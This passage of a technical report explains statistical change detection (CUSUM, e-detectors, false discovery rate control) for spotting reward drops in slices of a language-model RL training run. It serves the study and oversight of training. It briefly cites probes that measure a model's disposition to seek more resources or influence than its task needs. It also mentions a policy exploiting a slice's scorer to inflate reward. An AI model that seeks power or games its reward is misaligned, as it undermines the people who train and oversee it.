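where the sum covers every ordered pair of different scores in the same cluster. For slice A, each prompt is a cluster and n is 64. The expected result is 0.0038 + 0.0131 = 0.0169, or 0.13². A simpler method gives nearly the same answer. The monitor averages each prompt's rollouts first, then treats the 8 prompt means as the independent observations.

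### The delay for a thin slice

Suppose the constructed run also has a slice B with one prompt per step, 8 rollouts per prompt and a normal mean of 0.60. Its step mean has a standard deviation of √(0.24/1.78), or 0.37. With k = 0.05, an ARL of 10,000 steps needs a threshold of about 7.6, and CUSUM takes about 133 steps to detect a drop of 0.10, compared with 24 for slice A.

The table shows how the delay depends on the way rollouts are spread over prompts.

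| Prompts per step | Rollouts per prompt | Effective sample size | Standard deviation | Delay for a drop of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1.8 | 0.37 | 133 steps |
| 1 | 64 | 2.0 | 0.35 | 123 steps |
| 8 | 8 | 14.2 | 0.13 | 24 steps |
| 64 | 1 | 64 | 0.06 | 6 steps |

Extra rollouts for the same prompt add very little information here, because their effective sample size can never exceed 1/ρ = 2. Extra prompts help much more. But trainers like the one in *Olmo 3* need to compare several rollouts for each prompt, so using one rollout per prompt is suitable only for monitoring.

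### Steps with no prompts

Many thin slices are absent from most steps. CUSUM can handle this if each step counts in proportion to its number of prompts, n_t:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + n_t(m_t − x_t − k))

This follows from the likelihood ratio, because evidence from independent prompts is additive. When n_t is zero, the statistic keeps its last value. *Learning Where to Look* (Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule for a monitor that can observe only one of several streams at a time.

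When a step has no samples from a slice, leaving the slice's statistic unchanged is better than filling in a zero or repeating the last reward. Each zero would add 0.55 to slice B's statistic, causing a false alarm after 14 empty steps. Repeating the last reward would count one noisy prompt several times. The baseline m_t still has to change during empty steps, because the policy keeps learning from other prompts.

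Waiting for samples delays detection. If slice B appeared only every fourth step, detecting the drop would take about 390 steps at the same ARL of 10,000 steps. The method also assumes that a slice's absence is unrelated to its rewards, which is false if the log omits prompts that a filter removed.

### Rare events

Some slices have plenty of rollouts but few informative ones, because the event of interest is rare. Suppose 1% of a slice's rollouts end in broken output, and the monitor should detect a rise to 3%. CUSUM then adds log(0.03/0.01) = 1.10 for each broken rollout and log(0.97/0.99) = −0.02 for each intact one. After the rise, the statistic grows by 0.013 per rollout on average. A threshold of 9.2 guarantees an ARL of at least 10,000 rollouts. With that threshold, the first-order formula gives a detection delay of about 700 rollouts, which is probably an overestimate.

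These increments are valid only if rollouts are independent. If one prompt breaks all 8 of its rollouts, the statistic jumps by 8.8 and almost reaches the threshold. Recording only whether a prompt produced any broken output prevents this, but it discards the number of broken outputs.

The disappearance of rare successes is even harder to detect. If the success rate falls from 2% to 0.5%, each failure adds only log(0.995/0.98) = 0.015 to the test statistic, so it would take about 600 rollouts to reach the threshold even if every one failed.

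If the new rate is unknown, the monitor can estimate it. *Approximately Optimal Multi-Stream Quickest Change Detection* (Kartzman, Hawkins and Hale, 2026) uses a generalised likelihood ratio for events with a known normal rate. For every possible starting point of the change, the method multiplies the number of later observations by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between their rate and the normal rate, then takes the largest result.

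They also convert graded rewards to binary ones by a random draw. A reward of 0.7 becomes 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, which preserves the mean but adds noise. If a judge's scores have a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.20, the conversion raises the variance from 0.04 to 0.24, and detection takes about six times as many observations. The betting detector in the previous section avoids this added noise because it accepts any bounded reward.

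### Pooling related slices

Combining related slices can speed up detection if their rewards tend to fall together. Suppose ten language slices each have as few samples per step as slice B. If the mean reward drops by 0.10 in all ten, a CUSUM on their combined mean takes about 20 steps to detect it instead of 133. If it drops in only one, the combined mean falls by 0.01, and a CUSUM with k = 0.05 will probably never detect the drop.

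Shrinkage is a compromise between the two. It moves each slice's estimated shortfall dᵢ toward the group average d̄:

estimate = w·dᵢ + (1 − w)·d̄, where w = τ² / (τ² + v)

Here τ² is the variance of the true shortfalls across slices, and v is the noise variance of one slice's own estimate. With 25 steps of data, v is 0.0054 for a slice like B. If true shortfalls usually differ by about 0.03, τ² is 0.0009 and w is only 0.14. When one language drops by 0.10 and the other nine hold steady, its shrunken estimate averages 0.14 × 0.10 + 0.86 × 0.01, or about 0.023, which is less than a quarter of the true drop.

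Halme and Koivunen found a similar pattern in simulations with 100 streams, where they spread a change of constant total size over 1, 25, 50 or 100 streams. A version of CUSUM that uses the James-Stein estimator, a standard form of shrinkage, became more competitive as the change affected more streams. Methods that play down weak evidence from individual streams did best when the change affected only one. Halme and Koivunen suggest running both kinds of method in parallel. All these procedures raise a single alarm for the whole group, so someone still has to find out which slices fell.

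In a training run, pooling is safest when a pooled CUSUM runs alongside a separate CUSUM on each slice. The pooled CUSUM can detect a fall shared across slices early, and the separate ones can still detect a fall in a single slice.

### Fixed probe prompts

A monitor can also use a fixed set of probe prompts for the slice instead of relying on whichever prompts arrive during training. It keeps these prompts out of training, runs the policy on them at intervals, and compares the reward on each prompt with a reference checkpoint's reward on the same prompt. Because the prompts are fixed, the reference checkpoint only has to be run on them once.

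Pairing, or testing the reference and current policies on the same prompts, removes most of the noise from prompt difficulty. For example, slice B might have 40 probe prompts, each with 64 stored rollouts from the reference policy and 8 from the current policy. If each prompt is equally hard for both policies, the average difference in reward has a standard deviation of about 0.02. It would be about 0.08 if the policies answered different sets of 40 prompts.

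Probing every 25 steps, with 320 rollouts each time, would add 1% to the run's total rollouts. With an alarm threshold of three standard deviations, each probe would have about a 97% chance of detecting a drop of 0.10, and the average delay would be about 14 steps instead of 133. The chance of a false alarm in 2,000 steps would be about 10%. The reference has to be updated as the policy improves, with the same checks as for any older copy.

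This calculation is optimistic because a real fall may affect prompts unevenly. If one prompt in six falls from 0.60 to zero, the slice's average falls by 0.10, but the 40 probes may contain too few or too many of the affected prompts. This roughly doubles the standard deviation of the measured fall. Scoring the same probes repeatedly doesn't reveal this error, and Wang makes the same point about training curves in general.

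Wang also gives an example of how pairing and averaging help. Two training runs started from the same checkpoint and were tested on 500 software problems. In a paired comparison with one answer per problem, the runs differed by 1.7 standard errors. Averaging each problem's result over five consecutive checkpoints raised this to 3.5. However, this averaging would make a sudden fall appear later or less sharply.

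*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) tested paired probes on models after fine-tuning. One set had 30 questions about whether a model would seek more resources or influence than its task needed, each in six paraphrases. Kaplan treated the question as the independent unit because answers to paraphrases are correlated. The smallest change that such a set detects 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors, so halving that change takes four times as many questions. The smallest detectable change was about 3 percentage points for a model that gave the desired answer 95% of the time, and between 6.5 and 11 points for models that gave it about 85% and 63% of the time.

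Kaplan checked the method by sampling the same model twice. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, about as often as chance would predict. But scores for an unchanged model varied by up to about 3 points between server instances. A monitor that reuses stored reference rollouts could flag this variation as drift, so it makes sense to rerun the reference after any change to the inference system and before acting on an alarm.

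Whether probes detect drift can also depend on whether the model reasons before answering. After fine-tuning on data in which three quarters of the medical advice was harmful, a reasoning model showed no detectable drift on these questions with its reasoning on. With reasoning off, it gave the desired answer 30 points less often than the same model fine-tuned only on correct advice. Adding more probes without turning reasoning off wouldn't have revealed that difference.

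### Spending more rollouts on thin slices

Oversampling draws more prompts from a slice than its normal share. Raising slice B from 1 prompt a step to 8 cuts the detection delay from 133 steps to 24 and adds 56 rollouts a step, which increases the run's rollouts by about 4%. Doing this for twenty thin slices would increase them by nearly 90%. If the extra prompts replace others in the training batch, they also change what the policy learns. If a slice has few distinct prompts, training on them repeatedly can raise their rewards through memorisation while the policy gets worse on similar prompts.

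Oversampling a slice only when it looks suspicious takes far fewer prompts than oversampling it at every step. Suppose the monitor draws one prompt a step from slice B until the CUSUM statistic passes half its threshold, then draws 8 a step until the statistic reaches the threshold or returns to zero. The average delay falls to about 70 steps. On a healthy slice, the extra sampling starts about once every 500 steps and lasts about ten, so it adds an average of about 0.13 prompts a step.

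The rule resembles one that Halme and Koivunen attribute to Dragalin, for a monitor that can observe only one stream at a time. The monitor samples a stream until its CUSUM statistic reaches zero or the threshold. If the statistic reaches zero, the monitor moves to the next stream. Huang and colleagues point out that when several streams change by different amounts, the monitor can spend a long time on a small change even though a larger one in another stream would have caused an alarm much sooner.

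Gopalan, Lakshminarayanan and Saligrama prove in *Bandit Quickest Changepoint Detection* (2021) that the fastest detector samples the stream where the change is easiest to see. Since nobody knows which stream that is, practical methods have to explore. Huang and colleagues add an uncertainty bonus to each stream's average log-likelihood ratio and sample the stream with the highest total. The bonus shrinks as a stream gets more samples. They restart the averages regularly so that evidence from before the change doesn't dominate. In their simulations of ten streams, two shifted slightly and one shifted more (by a full standard deviation in the normal-data version). Their method had shorter delays than Dragalin's approach or sampling the streams in rotation.

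The advantage would probably be smaller for thin slices. By their formula, an ARL of 10,000 means the method restarts every 18 observations, and it uses the first ten to sample each stream once. With 20 slices, it would restart before sampling them all. A drop of 0.10 in slice B is also only 0.27 standard deviations per prompt, so a few observations would rarely detect it.

Kartzman and colleagues' method doesn't require knowing the size of the change, but it needs even more data. It picks a stream at random with probability min(1, M/t^(1/3)), where M is the number of streams and t is the number of observations since the estimated change point. With ten streams, every choice is random for the first 1,000 observations. Their evidence that delays approach the theoretical minimum comes from thresholds between 1,000 and 10,000, while an ARL of 3,000 needs a threshold of about 8. For a training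 run, the simpler rule of oversampling above half the threshold is easier to justify.

### Slices selected by their low rewards

Teams often care most about the worst results, so they may make a slice from the prompts that scored lowest at some step. Those prompts will usually score higher next time even if the policy hasn't changed, an effect called regression to the mean. This happens because they scored low partly because they are hard and partly by bad luck, and the bad luck is unlikely to repeat in full.

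With one rollout per prompt and the beta distribution described above, prompts in slice A that failed once have an average success rate of 0.30, and those that succeeded have an average of 0.80. A slice of failed prompts would seem to improve from zero to 0.30 on the next attempt, and a slice of "mastered" prompts would seem to fall from 1.00 to 0.80, which is twice slice A's real drop. More rollouts reduce the effect but don't remove it, since prompts with 8 successes out of 8 have an average success rate of about 0.96.

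The same bias affects the choice of what to monitor. Kaplan picked the resource-seeking questions partly because a preliminary test had shown a drop of about 18 points on them. On newly written questions, the drop was 12 points. The preliminary estimate was imprecise, so chance alone could explain the difference, but some shrinkage is expected when a group of questions is chosen partly for its large drop. New rollouts from the selected prompts give a fair starting level, as long as it excludes the scores used to select them.

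Tracking the share of low scores among all new prompts avoids the selection. In the constructed example, the policy fails all 8 rollouts on about 13% of slice A's prompts. Suppose that share rises to 25% while gains on easier prompts keep the mean at 0.60. A CUSUM on the mean would miss this, but a CUSUM on whether all 8 rollouts failed for each prompt would detect it in about 20 steps. Each prompt contributes one yes-or-no result, so the correlation between its rollouts no longer matters. The share still needs a relative baseline, because learning should lower its normal level.

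A low quantile also works for graded scores, but less well for success rates. The 10% quantile of slice A's prompt means is already zero, so it can't fall further. With only 8 prompts a step, a quantile from one step would also be very noisy. A monitor can instead set a cutoff at the 10% quantile of earlier scores and track the share of new scores below it.

### When a slice is too small

A slice is too small to monitor if the expected delay is longer than the part of the run in which an alarm would be useful. Suppose a slice like B gets one prompt every 20 steps. At an ARL of 10,000 steps, CUSUM needs about 58 prompts, or nearly 1,200 steps, to detect a drop of 0.10. In a run of 2,000 steps, it would typically not detect a drop at step 1,000 before the run ended.

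Estimating the baseline also takes data. After fifty steps of slice B, the estimate of its normal level has a standard error of 0.052, which is as large as k. Reducing that error to 0.02 would take nearly 340 steps. Feng and colleagues raise the same concern about monitoring patient subgroups, where estimating a separate threshold for each group may require more data and delay the use of a model.

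A retrospective test sets a useful lower limit. To detect a drop of 0.10 in slice B with 80% power, a comparison of fresh prompts from before and after the change needs

2 × 2.8² × 0.135 / 0.10² ≈ 212

prompts on each side, where 0.135 is the variance of one prompt's mean reward. A slice that contributes fewer than about 420 prompts to the whole run therefore can't reliably show such a drop, even with the complete log and a change exactly halfway through. A team can do this calculation before training, and *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, includes a tool for estimating the number of items needed.

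If a slice is below that limit, the team can merge it with similar slices, build a probe set, or accept that the monitor will detect only a much larger fall. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses a similar shortage of labels in medicine and proposes active labelling, which selects the cases most worth checking. When experts score the samples instead of a program, the same approach could make a small probe set affordable.

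If a test raises no alarm on such a slice, that is weak evidence that the slice is healthy. For each result that shows no drift, Kaplan also reports a bound, which is the smallest range centered on zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. For slice B, comparing 50 prompts before a given step with 50 after it would give a standard error of 0.073. Even if the measured change were exactly zero, the bound would be ±0.12, which is wide enough to include the drop of 0.10.

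## How should alarms from many slices be controlled?

False alarms add up quickly across slices. Suppose a larger version of the constructed run has 200 separate slices, all as noisy as slice A, with a CUSUM at k = 0.05 and h = 1.20 on each. Each detector gives a false alarm about every 10,000 steps, so all 200 together give one about every 50 steps, or about 40 in a run of 2,000 steps.

To restore the overall rate of one false alarm per 10,000 steps, each of the 200 slices needs an ARL of 200 × 10,000, or 2 million steps. By Siegmund's approximations, this raises the threshold from 1.20 to 2.09 and the delay for slice A's drop from about 24 steps to about 42. The extra 18 steps are log(200) divided by slice A's evidence of 0.296 per step. Because the added delay grows with the logarithm of the number of slices, going from 200 slices to 20,000 would add only 16 more steps. The delay grows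 much more for thin slices. For slice B, which has one prompt per step, the same correction raises it from 133 steps to about 276.

Thresholds can differ between slices. If slice A matters more than the rest, a team could give it a tenth of the total false alarm allowance instead of one two-hundredth. Its ARL would then be 100,000 steps and its delay about 31 steps, while the delay for each of the other 199 slices would grow by less than half a step.

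### What should the monitor limit?

One option is to limit the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of any false alarm. For the 200 slices, a 5% limit over 2,000 steps requires an ARL of about 7.8 million steps per slice, and slice A's delay becomes about 46 steps. *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (2026) applies the limit to a moving window instead of the whole run and sets the threshold by simulation. A moving window could suit a very long run, where a team can accept an occasional false alarm but not several in quick succession.

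The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false alarms among all alarms raised. If a bad batch of data makes reward fall in 20 slices and the monitor flags 22, an engineer may not mind that two are false. But when no slice has fallen, every alarm is false, so a single alarm makes the share 100%. On a healthy run, a 5% limit on the FDR is therefore the same as a 5% limit on the chance of any alarm, and the FDR limit is more lenient only when some slices have fallen.

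*Compound Sequential Change-point Detection in Parallel Data Streams* (Chen and Li, 2019) instead limits the share of changed streams among those still treated as normal. Its main example is a pool of exam questions, some of which leak to future candidates. At each step, the method computes the probability that each question has leaked and sorts the questions from lowest to highest probability. Starting with the lowest, it keeps as many questions as it can while their average probability stays at or below a limit, such as 5%. With five questions at 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.10 and 0.40, the running averages are 0.01, 0.015, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.112, so the method keeps the first four and removes the fifth.

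Chen and Li prove that no other method with the same limit keeps more questions in use on average at any time. The proof assumes that all streams follow the same known model, including how often changes happen. They also give an example with four dissimilar streams in which no method is best at every time. Slices in a training run are dissimilar too, and nobody knows in advance how often their rewards fall.

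The goal is also a poor fit for repairing individual slices. With a 5% limit, about ten of 200 slices could have fallen without an alarm. If slice A has certainly fallen and each of the others has a 3% chance of having fallen, the average probability is (1 + 199 × 0.03) / 200, or 3.5%. This is below the limit, so the method raises no alarm, even for A. The goal would make more sense for a team deciding which of several hundred training environments to keep.

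### False discoveries at the first alarm

Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2026), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, start from a conflict between the ARL and the FDR. A detector with a finite ARL eventually raises an alarm even if nothing ever changes. If nothing has changed and a team waits for that alarm, every flagged slice is a false discovery, so the FDR at that moment is 100% for any finite ARL.

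Measuring the FDR at fixed steps doesn't reveal this problem. In one of their simulations, an older procedure by Gandy and Lau monitored 100 streams that never changed. At steps 100, 200 and 400, it was flagging at least one stream in about 5% of runs, as intended, but in 91% of runs it flagged at least one stream at some point within the 400 steps.

Their solution is to let the permitted error grow with the expected time spent monitoring. They define error over patience (EOP) as the largest possible value of

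FDR at τ / E[τ]

over all stopping times τ with a finite expected value and all possible change times. If the EOP is at most α, the FDR at any such stopping time is at most α × E[τ]. For a run of at most 2,000 steps and an FDR limit of 10%, a team would set α = 0.10 / 2,000 = 0.00005. The limit then holds whether the team stops at the first alarm, at the fifth, or at any other moment it picks from the data so far.

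The e-d-BH procedure runs one e-detector, such as the betting statistic M, on each of K slices. At every step it sorts the K values from largest to smallest and finds the largest rank r at which the value is at least K / (αr). It then flags the top r slices. This is a version of the Benjamini-Hochberg method, the standard way to limit the FDR. The next table shows a constructed example with K = 200 and α = 0.00005, so K/α is 4 million.

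| Rank r | Value of M | 4,000,000 / r | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000,000 | 4,000,000 | No |
| 2 | 1,800,000 | 2,000,000 | No |
| 3 | 1,500,000 | 1,333,333 | Yes |
| 4 | 900,000 | 1,000,000 | No |
| 5 | 90,000 | 800,000 | No |

Rank 3 is the last to pass, so e-d-BH flags the top three slices, although none of them reaches 4 million. A simpler procedure, e-d-Bonferroni, flags only slices that reach 4 million, so it would flag none. It limits the expected number of false alarms rather than the share of alarms that are false.

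The proof for e-d-BH is short. If the procedure flags R slices, each of them has M ≥ K / (αR), which rearranges to 1/R ≤ αM/K. Adding this up over the falsely flagged slices gives

false share ≤ (α/K) × (sum of M over the slices that have not fallen)

Each M in that sum has an expected value of at most E[τ], by the definition of an e-detector. The sum has at most K terms, so the FDR is at most α × E[τ].

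The guarantee covers the slices flagged at one moment. A slice can lose its flag when its M drops, so a list of every slice ever flagged could contain a larger share of false flags. The theorem also allows only one change per slice. If a team repairs a slice and restarts its detector, the guarantee does not cover what follows.

### What the simulations found

Dandapanthula and Ramdas simulated 100 independent normal streams for 400 steps and shifted 10 or 50 of them by half a standard deviation at step 101. They measured how long each method took to flag 80% of the changed streams simultaneously. One of the other methods, SHEREF, comes from *Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks* (2025). It divides each statistic by the number of steps so far before applying the same ranking rule, and it handles streams that join or leave partway.

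| Method | Chance of any alarm when nothing changes | Steps to flag 80%, 10 changed | Steps to flag 80%, 50 changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-d-BH | 3% | 85 | 77 |
| e-d-Bonferroni | 3% | 104 | 112 |
| SHEREF | 6% | 77 | 68 |
| Separate detectors, no correction for the number of streams | 97% | 61 | 68 |

e-d-BH was 19 steps faster than e-d-Bonferroni when 10 streams changed and 35 steps faster when 50 did. The first alarm barely differed, coming after about 29 steps with e-d-BH and 30 with e-d-Bonferroni when 50 streams changed. The two procedures are therefore almost equivalent for a run where only slice A falls. SHEREF was faster than both because its threshold starts low and rises over time, but its guarantee holds only at steps chosen in advance.

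The same paper shows how much a method can depend on knowing how often changes happen. The share of false discoveries in one Bayesian method's first report was about 4% when the simulated changes followed the method's assumptions, but 69% when 50 streams all changed at step 101.

All the procedures in the table were given the streams' normal mean and the exact size of the shift. Neither is available for a slice on which the model is still learning, so detection delays in a real run would probably be longer.

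### Why late changes take longer to detect

A team might prefer an FDR limit that never loosens, however long the run, but Halme and Koivunen explain why this can delay detection. If the limit is α at all times, the chance of ever raising an alarm on a healthy system can't exceed α, so the ARL is infinite. The early methods that achieved this ran CUSUMs with thresholds that rise over time, so the threshold is already high when a late change happens.

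Dandapanthula and Ramdas give a version that divides a fixed amount of initial evidence among all possible change times, giving time j a weight of 1 / (j(j + 1)). A change at step ν then needs up to log(ν(ν + 1)) more evidence. For slice A, this delays detection by up to 39 steps if the drop comes at step 301 and 49 if it comes at step 1,500. With e-d-BH and a planned length of 2,000 steps, the corresponding extra evidence is log(2,000), a delay of about 26 steps whenever the drop comes. Most training runs have a planned length, so e-d-BH is the better choice except for changes in the first 44 steps. However, if the team later extends the run to 4,000 steps, the 10% limit under e-d-BH becomes 20%.

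### One alarm per slice or one for the whole run

Each alarm so far has identified a slice, but a monitor can instead combine the evidence from all slices into one statistic and report only that something has changed. Raising an alarm when any slice passes its threshold amounts to using the maximum of the slices' statistics. The monitor can also add up the CUSUM statistics of all the slices, or use a mixture that gives less weight to weak evidence from individual slices.

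Dandapanthula and Ramdas compared these on 50 streams with shifts of 0.4 standard deviations, setting every method to an ARL of about 1,000.

| Combined statistic | Delay, 5 streams changed | Delay, 25 streams changed |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum of the CUSUMs | 44 | 27 |
| Sum of the CUSUMs | 37 | 8 |
| Mixture | 34 | 9 |

The sum detected changes more than three times as fast as the maximum when half the streams changed, but only slightly faster when a tenth did. The maximum is better for detecting a fall in a single slice. In the constructed run with 200 separate slices, slice A's drop of 0.10 lowers the average over all slices by 0.0005. Even a CUSUM designed for that change would need more than 1,300 steps to detect it, compared with 42 for slice A's own detector. But if half the slices fall by 0.02, the average falls by 0.01, and a CUSUM on the average detects it in about 13 steps. The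 separate detectors would mostly miss this fall because it is well below their tolerance of 0.05.

A combined statistic can use a forecast or the best level so far as its baseline, but not the other slices. If all slices have equal weight and the monitor compares each one with the mean of the rest, the differences always add up to the same constant, so their average never changes.

Running both kinds of detector, as with pooled slices, adds little delay. Giving half the false alarm allowance to the combined statistic adds only about two steps to slice A's delay.

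### Slices that share a policy and prompts

Slices are not independent, although the calculations above treat them as if they were. One policy produces all the rewards, so a single bad update can lower rewards in many slices. Slices may also share prompts. The original constructed run has only 160 prompts per step, so with 200 slices of 8 prompts each, each prompt would belong to ten slices on average.

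For separate detectors, overlap between slices doesn't change the average number of false alarms, but it makes the alarms arrive in bursts. If the 200 slices were 20 groups of ten identical slices, a burst of ten false alarms would come about every 500 steps. The threshold of 2.09 would also be higher than necessary, because there would be only 20 distinct tests. Correcting for 20 tests instead of 200 would cut slice A's delay from 42 steps to 34. Real overlap is less regular, so a team could set the threshold by resampling whole steps from healthy runs, which keeps the rewards of all slices from the same step together.

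A combined statistic is much more sensitive to dependence. If each prompt belongs to ten slices, the average over 200 slices is as noisy as the average over 20 independent ones. An engineer who set the threshold as if all 200 were independent would get a false alarm about every 17 steps instead of every 10,000. With the correct threshold, detecting a fall of 0.01 in the average takes about 91 steps instead of 13.

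The guarantee for e-d-BH allows dependence between slices, but each e-detector has to remain valid given the past of all slices, not just its own. Dandapanthula and Ramdas describe a case that breaks this condition, where one stream reveals another's next value. Something similar could happen in a trainer that saves surplus rollouts for the next batch, if one slice's log records a rollout when the policy produces it and another's records it when the trainer uses it. Ordinary correlation within a step is harmless. In a test with 100 heavy-tailed streams and a correlation of 0.5 between them, the FDR stayed well below the 5% limit.

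Overlap also affects what the FDR means. Suppose one real fall lowers the rewards of 40 overlapping slices. The procedure counts 40 true discoveries, so the threshold for an unrelated slice drops from 4 million to about 100,000. An FDR of 10% then allows about four false alarms on unrelated slices, although there was only one real fall. Grouping slices that share most of their prompts, and counting each group once, avoids this.

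A shared baseline can cause worse errors. If each slice is compared with the mean of the others, and the policy finds an exploit in one large slice's scorer that raises its reward by 0.20, the baseline for every other slice could rise by 0.06. That exceeds the tolerance of 0.05, so the test statistics for nearly all healthy slices would drift toward an alarm. Correcting for the number of slices can't prevent this, because the baseline is wrong for all of them. Comparing each slice with the median slice would mostly solve the problem.

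### Choosing slices in advance or by search

The simplest slices are the ones a team already cares about, such as languages or domains. But reward may fall in a combination that nobody listed, such as long maths questions in Turkish. If a slice can specify one or more of four attributes, then ten languages, eight domains, five difficulty bands and four length bands give nearly 3,000 slices, and each prompt belongs to 15 of them.

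*Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues, 2024) presents DriftInspector, which automates the listing of subgroups for models already in use. It describes each example by attributes such as age band or job type. Before monitoring begins, it finds every combination of attribute values that covers at least a chosen share of the training data. With a minimum share of 1%, this gave 192,099 subgroups in a census dataset and 26,597 in a collection of face photographs. DriftInspector then compares each subgroup's accuracy in a recent window with its accuracy in a reference window, divides the difference by its estimated standard error, and raises an alarm if the result, t, exceeds 5.

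The researchers tested DriftInspector by flipping the labels or blurring the images of one subgroup at a time. They compared it with detectors that monitored only overall accuracy.

| Method | Drifts missed, census | False alarms, census | Drifts missed, faces | False alarms, faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriftInspector | 15% | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| ADWIN | 45% | 0% | 24% | 0% |
| Page-Hinkley | 26% | 2% | 2% | 57% |

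When the affected subgroup made up 10% or more of the census data, nearly all methods detected the drift, and DriftInspector's advantage came from smaller subgroups. The comparison mostly shows the value of monitoring subgroups, since ADWIN or Page-Hinkley could also monitor each one separately. Giobergia and colleagues report that running other detectors this way took at least 100 times as long as DriftInspector, which uses fast matrix operations to process all subgroups together.

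The threshold of 5 roughly controls false alarms from testing many subgroups. If t were normal, it would pass 5 in either direction by chance with probability 0.0000006, which gives about 0.1 false subgroups among 192,099. A threshold of 3 would give about 520. But the standard error assumes independent outcomes. With 8 correlated rollouts per prompt, as in the constructed run, it would be too small by a factor of about 2.1, and a threshold of 5 would be equivalent to one of 2.4. About 55 of 3,000 slices would then pass it by chance in a single comparison. Treating each prompt's average outcome as one observation corrects the standard error.

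An alarm may also identify the wrong slice. In one experiment, the researchers blurred photographs with a particular combination of four attributes. That subgroup ranked 17th by t, and many of the subgroups above it were narrower versions of it.

DriftInspector chooses its subgroups by how common they are in the training data, before using any of the results it will test. Choosing slices by how far their reward has fallen can cause false alarms if the same rewards are then used to test them. Suppose someone searches 10,000 unchanged slices, each as noisy as slice A, by comparing average reward in the 50 steps before some point with the 50 steps after it. Each difference has a standard error of 0.026. If the slices are independent, the largest apparent fall will be about 0.10, the same as slice A's real drop. Testing that slice again on the same rewards would seem to confirm a fall that arose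 by chance, because the search picked the slice for that fall.

Testing the slices on new data removes this bias. A monitor can search half of the prompts in each step and test the slices it finds on the other half. It can also start a new detector at zero when the search finds a slice and use only later rewards, although this adds the detector's usual delay. A faster check is to draw new prompts with the same attributes and run both the current policy and an older copy on them. If the search finds 20 suspicious slices, the threshold for the second test has to account for only those 20, not all 10,000 candidates.

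## How well do detectors work on real reward streams?

Detectors can work well on real rewards when the policy is fixed and its environment changes. There is much less evidence for policies that are still learning. A limited search of the literature found no experiment that ran CUSUM, Page-Hinkley or ADWIN on the training rewards of separate slices, although one may exist. The available experiments each test part of the problem.

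### Fixed agents in a changing environment

Greenberg and Mannor (2021), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on three simulated control tasks: keeping a pendulum upright, making a two-dimensional cheetah run, and making a humanoid walk. After training ended, they recorded between 3,000 and 10,000 episodes of each task in the original environment. They then changed the environment, for example by increasing the penalty for each movement, and measured how soon different tests detected the lower rewards.

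An episode in these tasks has 200 or 1,000 time steps, each with its own reward. Some time steps are much noisier than others, and in the cheetah task the rewards stay correlated for hundreds of time steps. A test on the mean reward ignores this structure. Greenberg and Mannor's test uses a weighted sum instead:

s = 1ᵀ Σ⁻¹ x

Here x is the list of rewards, 1 is a vector of ones, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the rewards, estimated from the healthy episodes. The test raises an alarm when s is too low. If the rewards were independent, the formula would divide each one by its variance, so the time steps with the lowest variance would count most. When the rewards are correlated, the formula also avoids counting the same evidence twice.

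Suppose an episode has two independent rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, and the mean of each falls by 0.1. The plain average also falls by 0.1, which is a fifth of its standard deviation. The weighted sum gives the second reward 100 times the weight of the first, and it falls by a full standard deviation. The plain average would therefore need about 25 times as many episodes to provide the same evidence. The variances in this example differ by a factor of 100, while those of different time steps in the pendulum task differ by a factor of up to 100,000.

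The threshold comes from a bootstrap, which simulates healthy data by resampling recorded data. Greenberg and Mannor draw whole episodes at random from the healthy record, which preserves the dependence within each episode, and join them into a long sequence. They run every test at every point in the sequence where it would run in practice, and record the smallest p-value to account for the repeated testing. After many repetitions, they set the threshold so that the smallest p-value falls below it in only 5% of the sequences. The same procedure covers several tests running in parallel, such as one that uses the last 3 episodes and another that uses the last 30.

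The bootstrap kept every test's false alarm rate close to the intended 5% per 30 episodes (per 50 for the cheetah) on new healthy episodes, even though the rewards were far from normal or independent.

When all the tests had the same false alarm rate, the weighted tests detected every increase in the penalty for movement on all three tasks, usually within a few episodes. The mean test, CUSUM and Hotelling's test, which looks for a change in several variables at once, had very poor detection rates. In the pendulum task, the mean test missed the change even when the penalty tripled. In some cheetah scenarios, these three standard tests did better with the first 100 time steps than with ten full episodes, because the later time steps were so noisy.

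The weights can also mislead. When the researchers lengthened the pendulum's pole, some rewards fell, but the heavily weighted ones rose slightly, and the simplest weighted test did badly. A combination of three tests, including the mean, did at least reasonably well in every scenario. When the researchers shortened the pole, the weighted tests could raise an alarm even though the mean reward had risen. The researchers count this as an early warning, but it would be a false alarm for a monitor that defines degradation by a slice's mean reward.

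These results don't show that CUSUM would do badly on a slice of language-model rollouts, because those rollouts often receive a single reward at the end, which leaves no time steps to weight. The weighting could help in slices whose episodes have many rewarded actions.

Both the weights and the bootstrap need a fixed policy, because they rely on future healthy episodes resembling the recorded ones. On slice A, a threshold based on the first steps would miss the later drop, just as an early baseline does. The weights would also go out of date. If the early policy always fails at a time step, the reward there has almost no variance, so that step would get a very large weight and keep it even after the policy had learned to succeed there half the time. Greenberg and Mannor present their method only for agents that have finished training.

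A team could still apply the bootstrap to the differences between a slice and its relative baseline, using logs from healthy runs. It would have to draw blocks of consecutive training steps to preserve the correlation between neighbouring steps.

### CUSUM on a changing mix of patients

Kundu, Doo and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI*, ran CUSUM on the outputs of a fixed model that classifies mammograms. The model's sensitivity, the share of positive cases it recognises, was 68% overall but only 51% for white patients aged 80 or over. To simulate drift, they drew 200 batches of 1,000 mammograms and, after batch 100, raised the share of one low-performing group in every batch by 30 percentage points. They used CUSUM to monitor the sensitivity of each whole batch. They report few false alarms and a short average detection delay.

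The model never changed in this experiment, so its expected sensitivity within each group stayed the same, and a separate CUSUM on each group would have had no change to detect. CUSUM detected the change in the mix of groups. The mix also changes when harder prompts enter a slice of a training run, and an alarm raised for that reason would be false.

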